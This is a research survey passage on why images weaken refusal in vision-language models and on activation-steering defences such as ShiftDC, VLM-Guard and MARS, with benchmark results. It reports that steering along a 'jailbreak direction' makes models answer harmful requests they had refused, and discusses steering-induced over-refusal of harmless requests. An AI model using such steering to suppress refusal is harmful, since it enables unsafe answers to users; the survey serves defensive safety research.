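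On the original VLSafe images, the dataset-level version reduced LLaVA-7B's unsafe answers from 61.53% to 5.41%, and the sample-level version reduced them to 3.15%. The original images are a better test than blank ones, because when the input image is blank, h_image equals h_blank and the sample-level formula with α = 1 returns h_text. The 1.24% unsafe rate on blank images is therefore unsurprising.

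A vector extracted from VLSafe alone also lowered LLaVA-7B's unsafe rate on the jailbreak prompts, from 21.52% to 6.06%. Much of the shift therefore seems to be common to different kinds of request.

The correction lowered LLaVA-7B's scores by about two points on both ScienceQA, a set of science questions, and LLaVA-Bench, which grades conversations about pictures. It lowered LLaVA-13B's scores by less than one point. Both tests measure ordinary ability and are not designed to detect over-refusal.

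### Splitting the shift in two

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) describe ShiftDC (Activation Shift Disentanglement and Calibration) in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*. The method splits the shift into a part that affects safety and a remainder that carries visual information, and removes only the first part. The paper appeared as a preprint in February 2025 and at the NeurIPS conference that year.

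The method needs a text-only version of each image input. To produce it, the researchers ask the model to describe the picture with the user's request in view, then replace the picture with this caption. For their analysis, they took 160 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, each with three kinds of image: a generated picture, an image of written words, and a combination of both. Requests in MM-SafetyBench are worded innocuously and the harmful part is in the image, whereas VLSafe states the harm in the text. The harmless requests came from LLaVA's training data.

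Zou and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B to separate harmful from harmless requests. In the middle layers, the probes were about 90% accurate on the captioned versions and about 65% accurate on the image versions. Probes trained on text and applied to image inputs classified about 95% of the harmless requests as safe, but also about 70% of the harmful ones. They concluded that images make harmful requests appear safer to the model, which they call "safety perception distortion". Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) argue instead that the models still recognise the harm. They also object to data in which only the image is harmful.

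ShiftDC computes a safety direction s from text, by subtracting the average activation on harmful requests from the average on harmless ones. It then compares an image input with its captioned version:

m = x_image − x_caption

m_s = ((m·s)/‖s‖²) s

x′ = x_image − m_s

The vector m is the modality shift, and m_s is its component along s. The vector s points from harmful to harmless, opposite to a refusal direction, but reversing or rescaling s doesn't change m_s. The example can therefore use r̂ in place of s.

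Suppose the captioned request has the activation (2, 1), and the image shifts it by m = (−2, −0.5) to (0, 0.5). The shift's projection onto r̂ is 0.6 × (−2) + 0.8 × (−0.5) = −1.6, so its component along r̂ is −1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.96, −1.28). The remainder, (−1.04, 0.78), is perpendicular to r̂. ShiftDC subtracts only the component along r̂, which moves the activation from (0, 0.5) to (0.96, 1.78) and restores its projection onto r̂ to 2.0.

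Zou and colleagues also compared harmful image requests that the model answered with those it refused. The average modality shift had a cosine similarity with the safety direction above 0.7 for the answered requests and below 0.2 for the refused ones. They interpret this as a link between the shift and the model's failure to refuse. But the comparison would probably give a similar result whatever caused the failure, because the last token's activation already reflects whether the model is about to refuse, so requests it is about to answer will tend to lie on the safe side.

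### What ShiftDC restores

The researchers tested ShiftDC on five models and counted any response without a refusal phrase as compliance. Results differ sharply between groups of MM-SafetyBench's 13 scenarios, which the overall average doesn't show. The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's average compliance rate on the eight clearly harmful scenarios, such as fraud and malware, with each scenario weighted equally.

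| Type of image | No correction | Caption instead of image | ShiftDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated picture | 17.7% | 8.9% | 7.9% |
| Written words | 52.7% | 13.2% | 9.6% |
| Both | 53.3% | 18.8% | 10.3% |

ShiftDC had much less effect in the other five scenarios, which concern politics and legal, financial or medical advice. With the combined images, average compliance fell from 98.0% to 97.0%. With images of written words, it fell from 96.0% to 87.9%, almost entirely because of a drop from 90.2% to 52.3% in the political lobbying scenario. The model complied with 92.0% of the text questions in these five scenarios, so ShiftDC had little refusal to restore.

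On the eight harmful scenarios, the same model complied with 22.5% of the text questions and 17.7% of the requests with generated pictures. A picture without writing therefore did not weaken refusal in this benchmark, although even a blank image weakened it in VLSafe. The comparison is rough because only the text questions state the harm openly.

Replacing the image with a caption also produces most of the improvement in the table. This is expected because ShiftDC gives the activation the same projection as the captioned version and so takes its safety signal from the caption. ShiftDC's clearest advantage over captions alone is that it preserves performance in ordinary use. On MM-Vet, which tests open-ended questions about images, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 30.5 without correction, 30.4 with ShiftDC and 25.4 with captions alone.

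ShiftDC's lower compliance could come from correcting many layers in succession. The published example code measures the shifts in advance, then corrects layers 10 to 31. The residual stream carries each correction forward, so if the next layer left the projection at 2.0 and the code added another 1.6, the projection would reach 3.6, well above the level of the text.

Zou and colleagues checked for false alarms by asking the corrected models whether benign requests were harmful. The rate of wrong answers rose by at most 1.6 points. This test measures how often the models label benign requests harmful, which can differ from how often they refuse them.

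### A safety direction from the language model

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) took a safety direction from the language model inside LLaVA-1.5-7B instead of estimating the modality shift. Their paper, *VLM-GUARD*, has the same first author as CMRM. They used 64 harmful and 64 harmless "how to" questions without images and subtracted the activations in pairs. They then extracted one or more directions from the differences using singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors.

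VLM-Guard then uses the leading direction as a gate. If a new input has a positive projection onto it, the method treats the input as harmful and enlarges its component along the extracted directions. With a single direction, the formula is:

h′ = h + α(h·r̂)r̂

In the example, the image input (0, 0.5) has a projection of 0.4, so the gate opens. With α = 4, the result is (0.96, 1.78), the same as with ShiftDC. If the image had pushed the projection below zero, the gate would have stayed closed and the method would have changed nothing. The paper also describes projecting the component out. On its own, that would be directional ablation and should weaken refusal, but the paper's final formula strengthens the component.

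LLaVA complied with 15% of 100 harmful requests when given only the text, and with 34% when also given a blank image. VLM-Guard lowered these rates to 4% and 6%. On another 100 requests that depend on both the text and the image, it lowered compliance from 72% to 6%.

These results suggest that a direction derived from text can still detect many harmful requests when an image is present. But the gate may also have opened for many harmless inputs. Besides compliance, the paper reports the perplexity of the answers, which would not show whether the model refused harmless requests.

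### Whether the shift causes the failure

Restoring refusal does not prove that the modality shift had removed it. Adding a refusal direction makes chat models refuse even harmless requests, so an intervention can produce refusals without correcting any shift. VLM-Guard also reduced compliance with text-only requests, which have no modality shift to correct. ShiftDC adds information from a caption that may describe the harmful content, so its success does not show that the model had detected that content in the image.

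CMRM uses neither a caption nor a refusal direction but has a similar problem. LLaVA-7B refuses nearly all VLSafe requests when they are given as text alone, but answers more than half of them when a blank image is added. The difference h_text − h_blank therefore includes the difference between activations that lead to refusal and those that lead to an answer. Adding this difference could induce refusal even if the rest of the shift were irrelevant.

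A cleaner test removes only the part of the shift that is perpendicular to the refusal direction. Guo, Guo and colleagues (*Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, 2026) did this in three newer models that accept text, images and audio. They estimated the refusal direction from harmful text requests that each model refused or answered, and the shift from matched text and multimodal requests. In the example, they would subtract the remainder (−1.04, 0.78) from (0, 0.5) to get (1.04, −0.28). The projection onto the refusal direction is still 0.4, so the correction does not add refusal directly.

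Still, compliance with harmful requests generally fell as they strengthened the correction. The projection onto the refusal direction rose in later layers, especially for harmful requests that the model had originally answered, and changed little for benign ones. This is better evidence that the shift interferes with refusal. It also undermines how ShiftDC divides the shift, because ShiftDC treats this perpendicular part as irrelevant to safety and keeps it.

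The test does not fully isolate the modality shift, because a vector perpendicular to one refusal direction can still have a component along another. Wollschläger and colleagues found several refusal directions in chat models. If subtracting random perpendicular vectors of the same length also restored refusal, the effect would not be specific to the modality shift.

Too little safety training on images could also explain the failure. For comparison, Liu and colleagues included LLaVA-7B fine-tuned on VLGuard, a set of image-and-text examples for safety training. Two ways of fine-tuning reduced the rate of unsafe answers on VLSafe from 61.53% to 2.03% and 0.23%, without any correction to the activations. The model's LLaVA-Bench score rose from 79.20 to about 88.

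The two explanations are compatible, since the image may move activations to a region where the model never learned to refuse. Measuring the modality shift before and after fine-tuning would help decide between them. If the shift is as large as before, a shift alone is not enough to cause the failure. If it has shrunk, training may have worked by bringing image inputs closer to text.

### Newer models

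The models in the original CMRM, ShiftDC and VLM-Guard experiments date from 2023 and early 2024. Guo and colleagues later tested ShiftDC on newer models, using image requests from Omni-SafetyBench. It reduced compliance from 82.1% to 53.0% in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, from 86.4% to 70.7% in MiniCPM-o-4.5 and from 83.8% to 54.1% in Qwen3-Omni-30B. It also damaged other abilities, lowering accuracy on an audio benchmark from 66.0% to 3.2% in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, although Zou and colleagues had designed the method only for images.

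*Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models via Causal Discovery* (2026) reports 10.31% compliance on MM-SafetyBench for Qwen2.5-VL with ShiftDC. Compliance was higher in two tests with images optimised to defeat refusal, at 15.7% and 19.73%.

The blank-image effect has largely disappeared in many newer models. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave openly harmful text requests to ten models, including versions of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 4. Adding a blank image changed refusal rates by between −7.4 and +10.0 points. In LLaVA-7B, a blank image had raised the rate of unsafe answers by 55 points, though that test used different requests and a different judge.

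In some models, a blank image now makes refusal more likely. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, attached a plain white image to harmless requests on sensitive topics. Refusal rose from 12% to 63% in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 12% to 46% in GPT-4o mini, while Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no significant change. The same image reduced compliance with harmful requests by 5 to 18 points. Among the open models they tested, Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal of harmless requests rose by a similarly large amount, but others showed no effect or refused them less often.

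Adding an image therefore does not weaken refusal in every vision-language model. Safety training may explain much of the difference between models, but neither of these two studies compared the same model before and after such training. Zhang and colleagues ruled out longer input as the cause of Qwen3-VL-8B's higher refusal rate with images. The model refused 54% of the sensitive but harmless requests as plain text, and no more than that when the researchers padded the text with neutral sentences. When they instead added blank images that took up about as many tokens, it refused 73% to 86%.

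## Whether models with images miss the harm or fail to act on it

When a vision-language model answers a harmful request that comes with a picture, it may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised it and answered anyway. ShiftDC assumes that the image makes the request look safer to the model. Three other lines of work explain these failures differently, and each explanation makes a different prediction about the activations.

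| Explanation | Activations before the answer | What should restore refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harm signal absent | Harmful requests look like harmless ones | Restoring the harm signal |
| Signal late | Signs of refusal peak in later layers than for text | Strengthening the signal in earlier layers |
| Signal disconnected from refusal | Answered harmful requests differ from both harmless and refused ones | Moving activations towards refusal, without new information about the harm |
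| Harm never gathered from the image | Requests that differ only in their pictures look alike | Describing the picture in words, or directing attention to its unsafe part |

The last explanation applies only when the picture carries the harm. The other three could also apply when the text states it openly.

### Harmful requests that get answered

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, argue that the harm signal is present but no longer triggers refusal. They object to ShiftDC's test requests because a failure could come from the innocuous rewording instead of the image, and because a picture can show a bomb more clearly than fraud or a privacy violation.

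They therefore used requests whose text states the harm. Their harmful set has 7,290 text-image combinations from the benchmarks HADES and MM-SafetyBench, and their harmless set has 3,000 ordinary image questions from LLaVA's training data. They divided the harmful requests into those the model refused and those it answered, which they call jailbreaks, and compared the activations at the last token.

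In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first principal component separated harmless requests from harmful ones, whether or not the model answered them. The second separated refused requests from answered ones. In the middle and later layers, linear probes could distinguish almost perfectly between harmless requests, harmful requests the model refused, and harmful requests it answered. Two other models, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B, gave similar results. These findings resemble those of Zhao and colleagues, who found that text models encode harmfulness and refusal separately.

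As in ShiftDC's comparison, the separation between refused and answered requests is unsurprising. The separation between harmful and harmless requests matters more, but the harmless examples come from another data set with different wording and kinds of picture, so a probe could tell them apart by those differences instead of by harm. Harmless requests written and illustrated in the style of HADES would make a better comparison.

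Wei and colleagues also found safety warnings in a substantial fraction of the harmful answers. They searched for words such as "illegal" and "unethical", and for phrases such as "please note that" and "it is essential to", which are also common in ordinary instructions. In their published example, one of these phrases introduces part of the harmful advice, although the same answer ends by warning that the activity is illegal. They therefore probably overcounted the answers that contain safety warnings.

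### Removing the shift towards compliance

To find a direction from refusal to compliance, Wei and colleagues took 50 answered and 50 refused requests from HADES:

d = (μ_answered − μ_refused) / ‖μ_answered − μ_refused‖

Here μ is a group's mean activation at a given layer. The result, which the paper calls the jailbreak direction, is a refusal direction with its sign reversed. Both groups contain only harmful requests, so this direction should capture little difference in harmfulness.

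They then measured how far the image moves the activation along d, and subtracted that movement:

s = (h_image − h_text)·d

h′ = h_image − s d

The correction applies only to the last token at layers where the cosine similarity between the whole shift and d exceeds 0.2. If d = −r̂, the arithmetic is the same as in ShiftDC, and the two-dimensional example again ends at (0.96, 1.78). But the two methods use different directions, and this one compares the image input with the same request without the picture, while ShiftDC compares it with a captioned version.

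The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B when each request came with a generated picture and written keywords, along with scores on two tests of ordinary ability.

| Correction | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | MM-Vet | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9 | 81.4 | 32.1 | 64.0 |
| CMRM | 74.5 | 48.7 | 15.3 | 45.2 |
| ShiftDC | 72.9 | 45.7 | 30.0 | 64.1 |
| Shift along d | 12.4 | 11.7 | 31.6 | 64.0 |
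| Same amount along a random direction | 84.2 | 81.7 | – | – |

The CMRM scores conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, who reported a loss of only about two points on ScienceQA. Wei and colleagues ran the version that computes a separate correction for each request. The difference in losses suggests that the results depend heavily on implementation details.

Removing the shift along d restored far more refusal than removing it along ShiftDC's harmful–harmless direction. This favours the explanation that the model detects the harm but fails to act on it, since the correction adds no new description of the harm. However, the comparison is uneven because Wei and colleagues computed d from the model's own refusals and answers to image requests, whereas ShiftDC's direction comes from harmful and harmless text. A direction computed from refusals and answers would probably control refusal better,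 whatever had caused the failure.

The opposite intervention added movement along d to harmful requests that the model had refused. Depending on the strength, between 67.7% and 80.1% of these requests then received unsafe answers, compared with at most 1.6% for a random direction. Moving the model either way along d therefore changes whether it gives unsafe answers. The effect is not specific to one kind of harm, because directions computed from a single category, such as animal abuse or financial crime, worked nearly as well on the other four categories as the original direction did.

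These results support a version of the single-direction account in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but the experiments did not test whether the direction could make the model refuse harmless requests. The scores on ordinary tasks cannot replace that test, because the threshold of 0.2 leaves most harmless inputs almost unchanged and neither benchmark measures over-refusal. If the correction also made the model refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, it would be inducing refusal broadly instead of reconnecting refusal to the harm the model recognises.

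Newer models give fewer unsafe answers even without the correction. On HADES, Qwen2-VL-7B gave unsafe answers to 14.9% of requests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 11.1% and Qwen3-VL-8B to 2.4%. The correction lowered these rates to 2.8%, 2.0% and 0.9%.

### What a blank image adds

Wei and colleagues state that a blank image raises LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of unsafe answers on HADES by 28.13 percentage points (written as "28.13%"), but they don't give the rates themselves. *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which introduced HADES, reports rates of 26.13% for text alone and 54.13% with a blank image. That is a rise of 28.00 points, or 107% in relative terms. HADES has 750 requests, so the two figures for the rise differ by a single request.

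With a real picture related to the harm, the rate rose further, to 68.13%. Two-thirds of the total increase therefore occurred with a blank image. Weak attention to an unsafe part of the picture cannot explain this part of the failure, because a blank image contains no harm and the text states the request in full.

The remaining 14 points are also hard to explain as a failure to notice harm in the picture. A harmful picture gives the model more evidence that the request is harmful, yet it made compliance more likely. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern when they covered generated pictures with varying amounts of noise. As the pictures became clearer, the activations moved further along d and LLaVA gave unsafe answers more often. A picture's relevance to the request may matter more than its harmfulness, because pictures that matched the request's wording more closely also caused larger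 shifts.

### Refusal words in each layer

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, looked for signs of refusal in every layer. They converted the last token's activation at each layer into a score for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary, using the matrix that the model normally applies only after its last layer. They then compared these scores with a refusal vector r that has a 1 for each of about 20 chosen tokens, such as "sorry", "unfortunately", "illegal" and "dangerous", and a 0 for every other token:

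F_l = cos(h_l W, r)

Here h_l is the activation at layer l and W is the conversion matrix. If the vocabulary has only four tokens and the first two are in the refusal set, then r = (1, 1, 0, 0). Scores of (2, 1, 2, 0) give F = 3 / (3 × √2) ≈ 0.71, while scores of (0, 1, 2, 2) give F = 1 / (3 × √2) ≈ 0.24.

The researchers used six safe and six unsafe prompts to find the layers where this measure, F, differed most between the two groups. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, these were layers 16 to 29. Combining F over the selected layers gives one score for each request before the model writes anything. On MM-SafetyBench, the score ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one 99.7% of the time in LLaVA, 99.1% in CogVLM and 91.0% in Qwen-VL.

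This is evidence that the models register something unusual about harmful image requests, but it may not be the harm. The harmless examples came from MM-Vet, whose questions differ from the harmful ones in style as well as content. On the text-only XSTest, where the harmless requests sound dangerous, the three models reached only 86.8%, 83.4% and 76.2%.

The claim that images delay refusal comes from comparing direct requests with indirect versions, each with and without a generated picture. For direct requests, the measure was high with or without a picture. For indirect requests, it was lower and peaked later, and adding a picture delayed the peak further. Jiang and colleagues report that failures are more common when the peak comes late, but they show curves for only these four kinds of request. The delayed curves are also weaker, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of timing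 from that of strength.

Direct requests with a picture showed a strong signal and no delay, which also suggests that adding an image is not enough to delay refusal. This fits the idea that the model needs more layers to work out an indirect request, and that a picture is one thing that can make a request indirect.

Jiang and colleagues also multiplied the weights of layers 16 to 29 by 1.1 or 1.2. This raised the number of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that LLaVA rejected from 33 to 47 at 1.1 and 49 at 1.2. Those layers therefore influence refusal, but the experiment does not show that an earlier signal would prevent harmful answers. Testing that would require strengthening the signal only in earlier layers, on harmful requests the model normally answers.

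### Attention to the unsafe part of the picture

Park and Choi (2025) proposed in *Risk-adaptive Activation Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models* that models fail because they pay too little attention to dangerous objects in pictures. Park, Seo and colleagues (2025) extended this analysis in *Attention Misses Visual Risk* by asking LLaVA-1.5-7B "How can I make the item in the image?" about 100 pictures of safe objects, such as chairs, and 100 of unsafe ones, such as firearms. The question was always the same, so only the picture could show whether the request was harmful.

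The measure of attention to each image token was the largest weight that any text token gave it, averaged over the three attention heads most focused on the image. In the published examples, the weights on the object were small for both safe and unsafe pictures.

They also used the Fisher discriminant ratio to measure how well the last token's activations separated the two sets. In one dimension, this ratio is the squared difference between the group means divided by the sum of the group variances. It stayed low across layers, and adding a safety prompt with instructions to refuse unsafe requests did not raise it. The prompt made the outputs more like refusals for both safe and unsafe objects. Adding a one-sentence description of the picture increased both the attention to the object and the separation.

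LLaVA wrote these descriptions itself, so it could extract the relevant content from the picture when asked. Without them, it failed to separate the two sets, which suggests that it does not extract that content while processing the original question. But a description that names a weapon also puts the harm into the text, which would increase the separation even if the model attended to the picture no more than before. The separation was greater with both picture and description than with the description alone, so the picture contributed too. Increasing the model's attention to the object without adding words would test the proposed cause.

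The ratio's size depends heavily on a small constant added to keep the calculation stable, because LLaVA's activations have 4,096 numbers per token and 100 pictures per group are too few to estimate their variances reliably. Comparing the ratio across versions of the question is therefore more informative than any single value.

The effect on answers supports the same conclusion. On 500 requests with harmful content written in the image, LLaVA gave unsafe answers 59.3% of the time. A safety prompt from another method reduced this only to 52.0%, while Park and colleagues' safety prompt with a description reduced it to 2.8%. For these requests, telling the model to refuse harm helped little until the harmful content also appeared in the text.

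### Telling the explanations apart

Wei and colleagues tested the same kinds of picture with text that states the harm and with harmless-sounding text, but they did not compare the two. The table makes that comparison, using the percentage of unsafe answers without any correction.

| Model | HADES, harm in text | HADES, harm only in image | MM-SafetyBench, harm in text | MM-SafetyBench, harm only in image |
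|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.9 | 67.0 | 81.4 | 67.2 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 71.7 | 66.8 | 73.1 | 62.3 |
| InternVL-Chat-19B | 31.7 | 67.7 | 73.1 | 47.7 |

If models gave unsafe answers mainly because they missed the harm in the picture, stating that harm in the text should lower the rate of unsafe answers. That happened only for InternVL on HADES. In the other five comparisons, the models gave more unsafe answers when the text stated the harm. Grading may account for some of this increase, since a model that misunderstands a vague question can give a useless answer that counts as safe. But weak attention to the picture still leaves much of the high rate of unsafe answers to openly harmful text unexplained.

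The evidence is more mixed for requests where the harm is only in the picture. On MM-SafetyBench, adding a safety prompt to LLaVA lowered the rate from 81.4% to 35.3% when the text stated the harm, but only from 67.2% to 45.8% when it did not. This suggests that LLaVA may overlook some visual harm. In ShareGPT4V, the same prompt lowered both rates to about 13%, so it made little difference whether the text stated the harm.

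Models can often identify visual harm when asked to. *V-DEAL* (2026), a study of video safety, tested six models on 300 videos, and 89.94% of their responses at least partly matched a reference description of the harmful intent. The models can therefore probably perceive the harm, but they may process a video differently when asked to look for harm than when asked to help with a task.

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li and colleagues also paired a neutral question with different images. Depending on the model, the models refused 10% to 93% of the time when the image showed a harmful scene, and 61% to 100% of the time when it showed harmful text. These models can therefore refuse harmful content in an image, especially when it is written out.

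It is still hard to tell whether models miss the harm or recognise it but fail to refuse. ShiftDC found that probes had difficulty separating harmful from harmless requests when only the picture carried the harm, while Wei and colleagues found the two easy to separate when the text stated it. Both findings could be right for their own data. HiddenDetect does not settle the question, because its word list mixes signs of harm, such as "illegal", with signs of refusal, such as "sorry". A high score could reflect either, and a late, weak peak could mean that the model recognises the harm slowly or that recognising it barely activates refusal.

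A more decisive experiment would use matched requests, with the harm in either the text or the image, and measure harmfulness and refusal along separate directions at every layer. If the harm signal were disconnected from refusal, harmfulness would be high and refusal low. If the signal were absent, both would be low whenever an image was present. If the model never picked up harm from the image, both would be low only when the text was innocuous. If the signal were late, it would reach its usual strength, but in later layers.

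The model's answers can provide a simpler check. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) separately judges whether each response shows awareness of the specific hazard and whether it withholds the requested help. Answers that name the danger but still help count as "informed compliance", and refusals that show no understanding of the danger count as "blind refusal". Separating the two judgements avoids treating every refusal as recognition of harm and every harmful answer as a failure to recognise it. However, this method can miss cases where a model represents a danger internally but doesn't mention it.

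## Applying a text-derived refusal direction to images and video

Wei and colleagues computed their direction from a model's responses to requests with harmful pictures, which are harder to collect than harmful text. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) tested whether a direction taken from text alone could make models refuse harmful images and videos. VLM-Guard had already applied such a direction to LLaVA-1.5-7B, but its evaluation did not show how often the model then refused harmless requests. D'Incà and colleagues tested newer models on both safe and unsafe pictures.

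### Steering along the text direction

The researchers ran each model on 100 harmful prompts from the MaliciousInstruct data set and 100 harmless prompts from Alpaca. They kept the harmful prompts that the model refused and the harmless ones that it answered, then took the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the last end-of-prompt token in every layer.

The first experiment used Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL 3.5 8B. The models captioned pictures from ViSU, a collection of paired safe and unsafe images, while the researchers steered one layer at a time:

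h′ = h + α(h·r̂)r̂

This is VLM-Guard's formula without its gate. With α = 1, the formula doubles the activation's component along r̂, which pushes the model towards refusal if the projection is positive and away from refusal if it is negative.

At most layers, the steered models refused unsafe images more often than safe ones. The direction came entirely from text, so something that separates harmful from harmless text prompts must also separate unsafe from safe images.

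At some layers, however, the steering was far less selective. At layer 10 of Gemma 3, the model refused 96.4% of the safe images. Increasing α made Qwen3-VL and InternVL refuse more of both the safe and unsafe images. It also lowered accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of reasoning about images. Gemma 3 tolerated less steering, and its refusal rate on unsafe images was already falling at α = 2.

### Centring on coloured images

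D'Incà and colleagues traced the excess refusals to a component that all image inputs share. In Gemma 3, the activations for safe and unsafe images both pointed along the refusal direction, so the formula strengthened refusal for both.

They measured the problem with a separation score:

Sep = (mean cosine similarity with r̂ on unsafe images) − (mean cosine similarity with r̂ on safe images)

A high score means that unsafe images align with the refusal direction much more than safe ones do. The scores were low in all three models and close to zero in Gemma 3.

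To estimate the shared component, the researchers averaged each model's activations on randomly coloured images. They then subtracted this neutral mean from the activation of each real input. Suppose safe images have an average projection of 1.3 and unsafe ones 2.1. Both are positive, so the original formula pushes both towards refusal. If the neutral mean has a projection of 1.5, subtracting it changes the averages to −0.2 and 0.6. A rule that steers only inputs with positive projections would then affect an average unsafe image but not an average safe one.

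Centring raised the separation score in all three models, but part of the rise may come from the measure itself. Subtracting the same vector from every activation doesn't change the difference between two projections. But the score uses cosine similarity, which also divides by the activation's length, and removing a large shared component makes activations shorter. If the difference between two projections is 0.8 and every activation's length falls from 10 to 2, the score rises from 0.08 to 0.40. Centring is useful because it moves the zero point, and the steering depends on the sign of the projection.

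The neutral mean also includes whatever the prompt and chat template contribute to the activation, so it does not isolate the effect of the image. It is easy to estimate, though, since eight coloured images gave nearly the same results as 128.

### The gate, the step and the layer

The full method, Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS), leaves an input unchanged if its centred projection is zero or negative. Otherwise, it measures the distance R from the centred activation to the nearer of two averages, one for refused text prompts and one for answered ones. It then scales the steering vector to this length. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the paper's formulas reduce to:

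h′ = h + R r̂, if (h − μ_neutral)·r̂ > 0

h′ = h, otherwise

The gate therefore only switches the step on or off. Inputs with centred projections of 0.01 and 0.6 receive steps of the same size if their distances R are the same, although the first input barely differs from a coloured image.

D'Incà and colleagues chose R to keep the steered activation within the region that the text prompts cover. But R measures distance across all dimensions, while the step goes only along r̂. If an activation is 5 units from the nearest average, mostly in directions unrelated to refusal, MARS still moves it 5 units towards refusal. MARS also adds the step to the original activation without removing the modality shift, whereas CMRM subtracts that shift.

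MARS steers at a single layer, on all prompt tokens and the first generated token. It chooses the layer with a second set of text prompts, 100 harmful ones from HarmBench and 100 more from Alpaca. Each layer receives three scores:

- the cosine similarity between the original refusal direction and one computed from the new prompts
- the accuracy of classifying the new prompts by the nearest of the original averages
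- how far the new harmless prompts lie, on average, on the harmless side of the midpoint between those averages

The method rescales each score to run from 0 to 1 across layers, adds the three and takes the layer with the highest total. This gave layer 26 in Gemma 3, 25 in InternVL and 23 in Qwen3-VL. In the first experiment, refusal of unsafe images had peaked at layers 31, 19 and 16 respectively, so the best layer for text is not necessarily the one where uncentred steering produces the most refusals. Without the second score, InternVL's refusal of safe images rose from 10.3% to 32.8%. For each Qwen model, the method chose the same layer whichever score the researchers dropped.

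### Refusal of safe and unsafe images

The full evaluation added Molmo2 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. The table gives the percentage of ViSU images that each model refused to caption.

| Model | Safe, no steering | Safe, MARS | Safe, MARS without centring | Unsafe, no steering | Unsafe, MARS | Unsafe, MARS without centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 18.2 | 43.3 | 26.4 |
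| Molmo2 8B | 0.1 | 7.3 | 99.2 | 0.2 | 68.1 | 97.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.5 | 10.3 | 63.9 | 11.2 | 70.4 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1 | 2.2 | 14.8 | 14.2 | 78.5 | 97.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 5.3 | 22.9 | 51.1 | 66.4 |

The need for centring is clearest in Molmo2, which refused nearly every image, safe or unsafe, without it. In the two Qwen models, centring works more like a stricter threshold, preventing most refusals of safe images but also some refusals of unsafe ones.

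The researchers compared MARS with SASA, a method that trains a classifier on multimodal safety data. SASA was less consistent. With SASA, Gemma 3 refused 90.0% of unsafe images but also 71.1% of safe ones, and Qwen3-VL refused only 20.1% of unsafe images.

MARS changed accuracy on MMMU and MMMU-Pro by at most 0.1 points in four of the models. In Qwen3.5, accuracy fell from 50.8% to 38.2% on MMMU and from 35.6% to 24.5% on MMMU-Pro. The model lost about a quarter to a third of its accuracy, though D'Incà and colleagues describe this as modest over-refusal. The models always picked the most probable token, so an answer could change only if the gate opened and MARS steered the input. The drop on MMMU therefore means the gate opened on at least an eighth of the questions. The same model refused only 0.6% of safe ViSU images, so a captioning test can miss damage to other harmless tasks.

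### Refusal phrases and safe answers

The researchers counted a response as a refusal if it contained any of 15 phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't". On HADES, they also had a version of Llama Guard judge whether each response was safe. They paired the harmful pictures with a harmless prompt because the models already refused 76.6% to 96.5% of the requests when the text stated the harm.

| Model | Refusal phrase, no steering | Refusal phrase, MARS | Judged safe, no steering | Judged safe, MARS |
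|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.9% | 59.2% | 37.4% | 82.1% |
| Molmo2 8B | 17.2% | 95.8% | 41.0% | 97.6% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 16.7% | 88.3% | 62.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 62.0% | 98.3% | 92.0% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 65.3% | 99.5% | 91.2% | 99.8% |

The paper also gives 92.0% instead of 95.8% for refusal by Molmo2 with MARS.

Both measures improved in all five models, so phrase matching alone doesn't explain the gains, but their size depends on the measure. In Qwen3-VL, refusals rose by 36.3 points but safe responses by only 7.6, because at least 30% of the unsteered responses were safe without containing a refusal phrase. In InternVL, the classifier labelled at least 8.5% of the steered responses unsafe even though they contained a refusal phrase. Some of these responses may have apologised and then complied, or the classifier may have mislabelled real refusals.

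On MM-SafetyBench, MARS produced more refusals in four of five models than AdaSteer, a steering method for text models that also needs no multimodal safety data. The exception was Qwen3.5, which refused 80.0% of requests with AdaSteer and 76.9% with MARS.

### Video

Video-SafetyBench contains 2,264 pairs of a video and a text request. The researchers used it to test four models on harmful videos with innocuously worded requests, and the table gives the models' refusal rates. ECSO, another comparison method, has the model check its own answer and rewrite it if it is unsafe.

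| Model | No steering | ECSO | AdaSteer | MARS | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2 8B | 28.8% | 47.2% | 39.6% | 69.2% | 88.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 4.7% | 9.0% | 6.6% | 11.9% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 28.8% | 32.0% | 49.7% | 88.2% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 26.2% | 34.9% | 67.8% | 78.2% | 88.6% |

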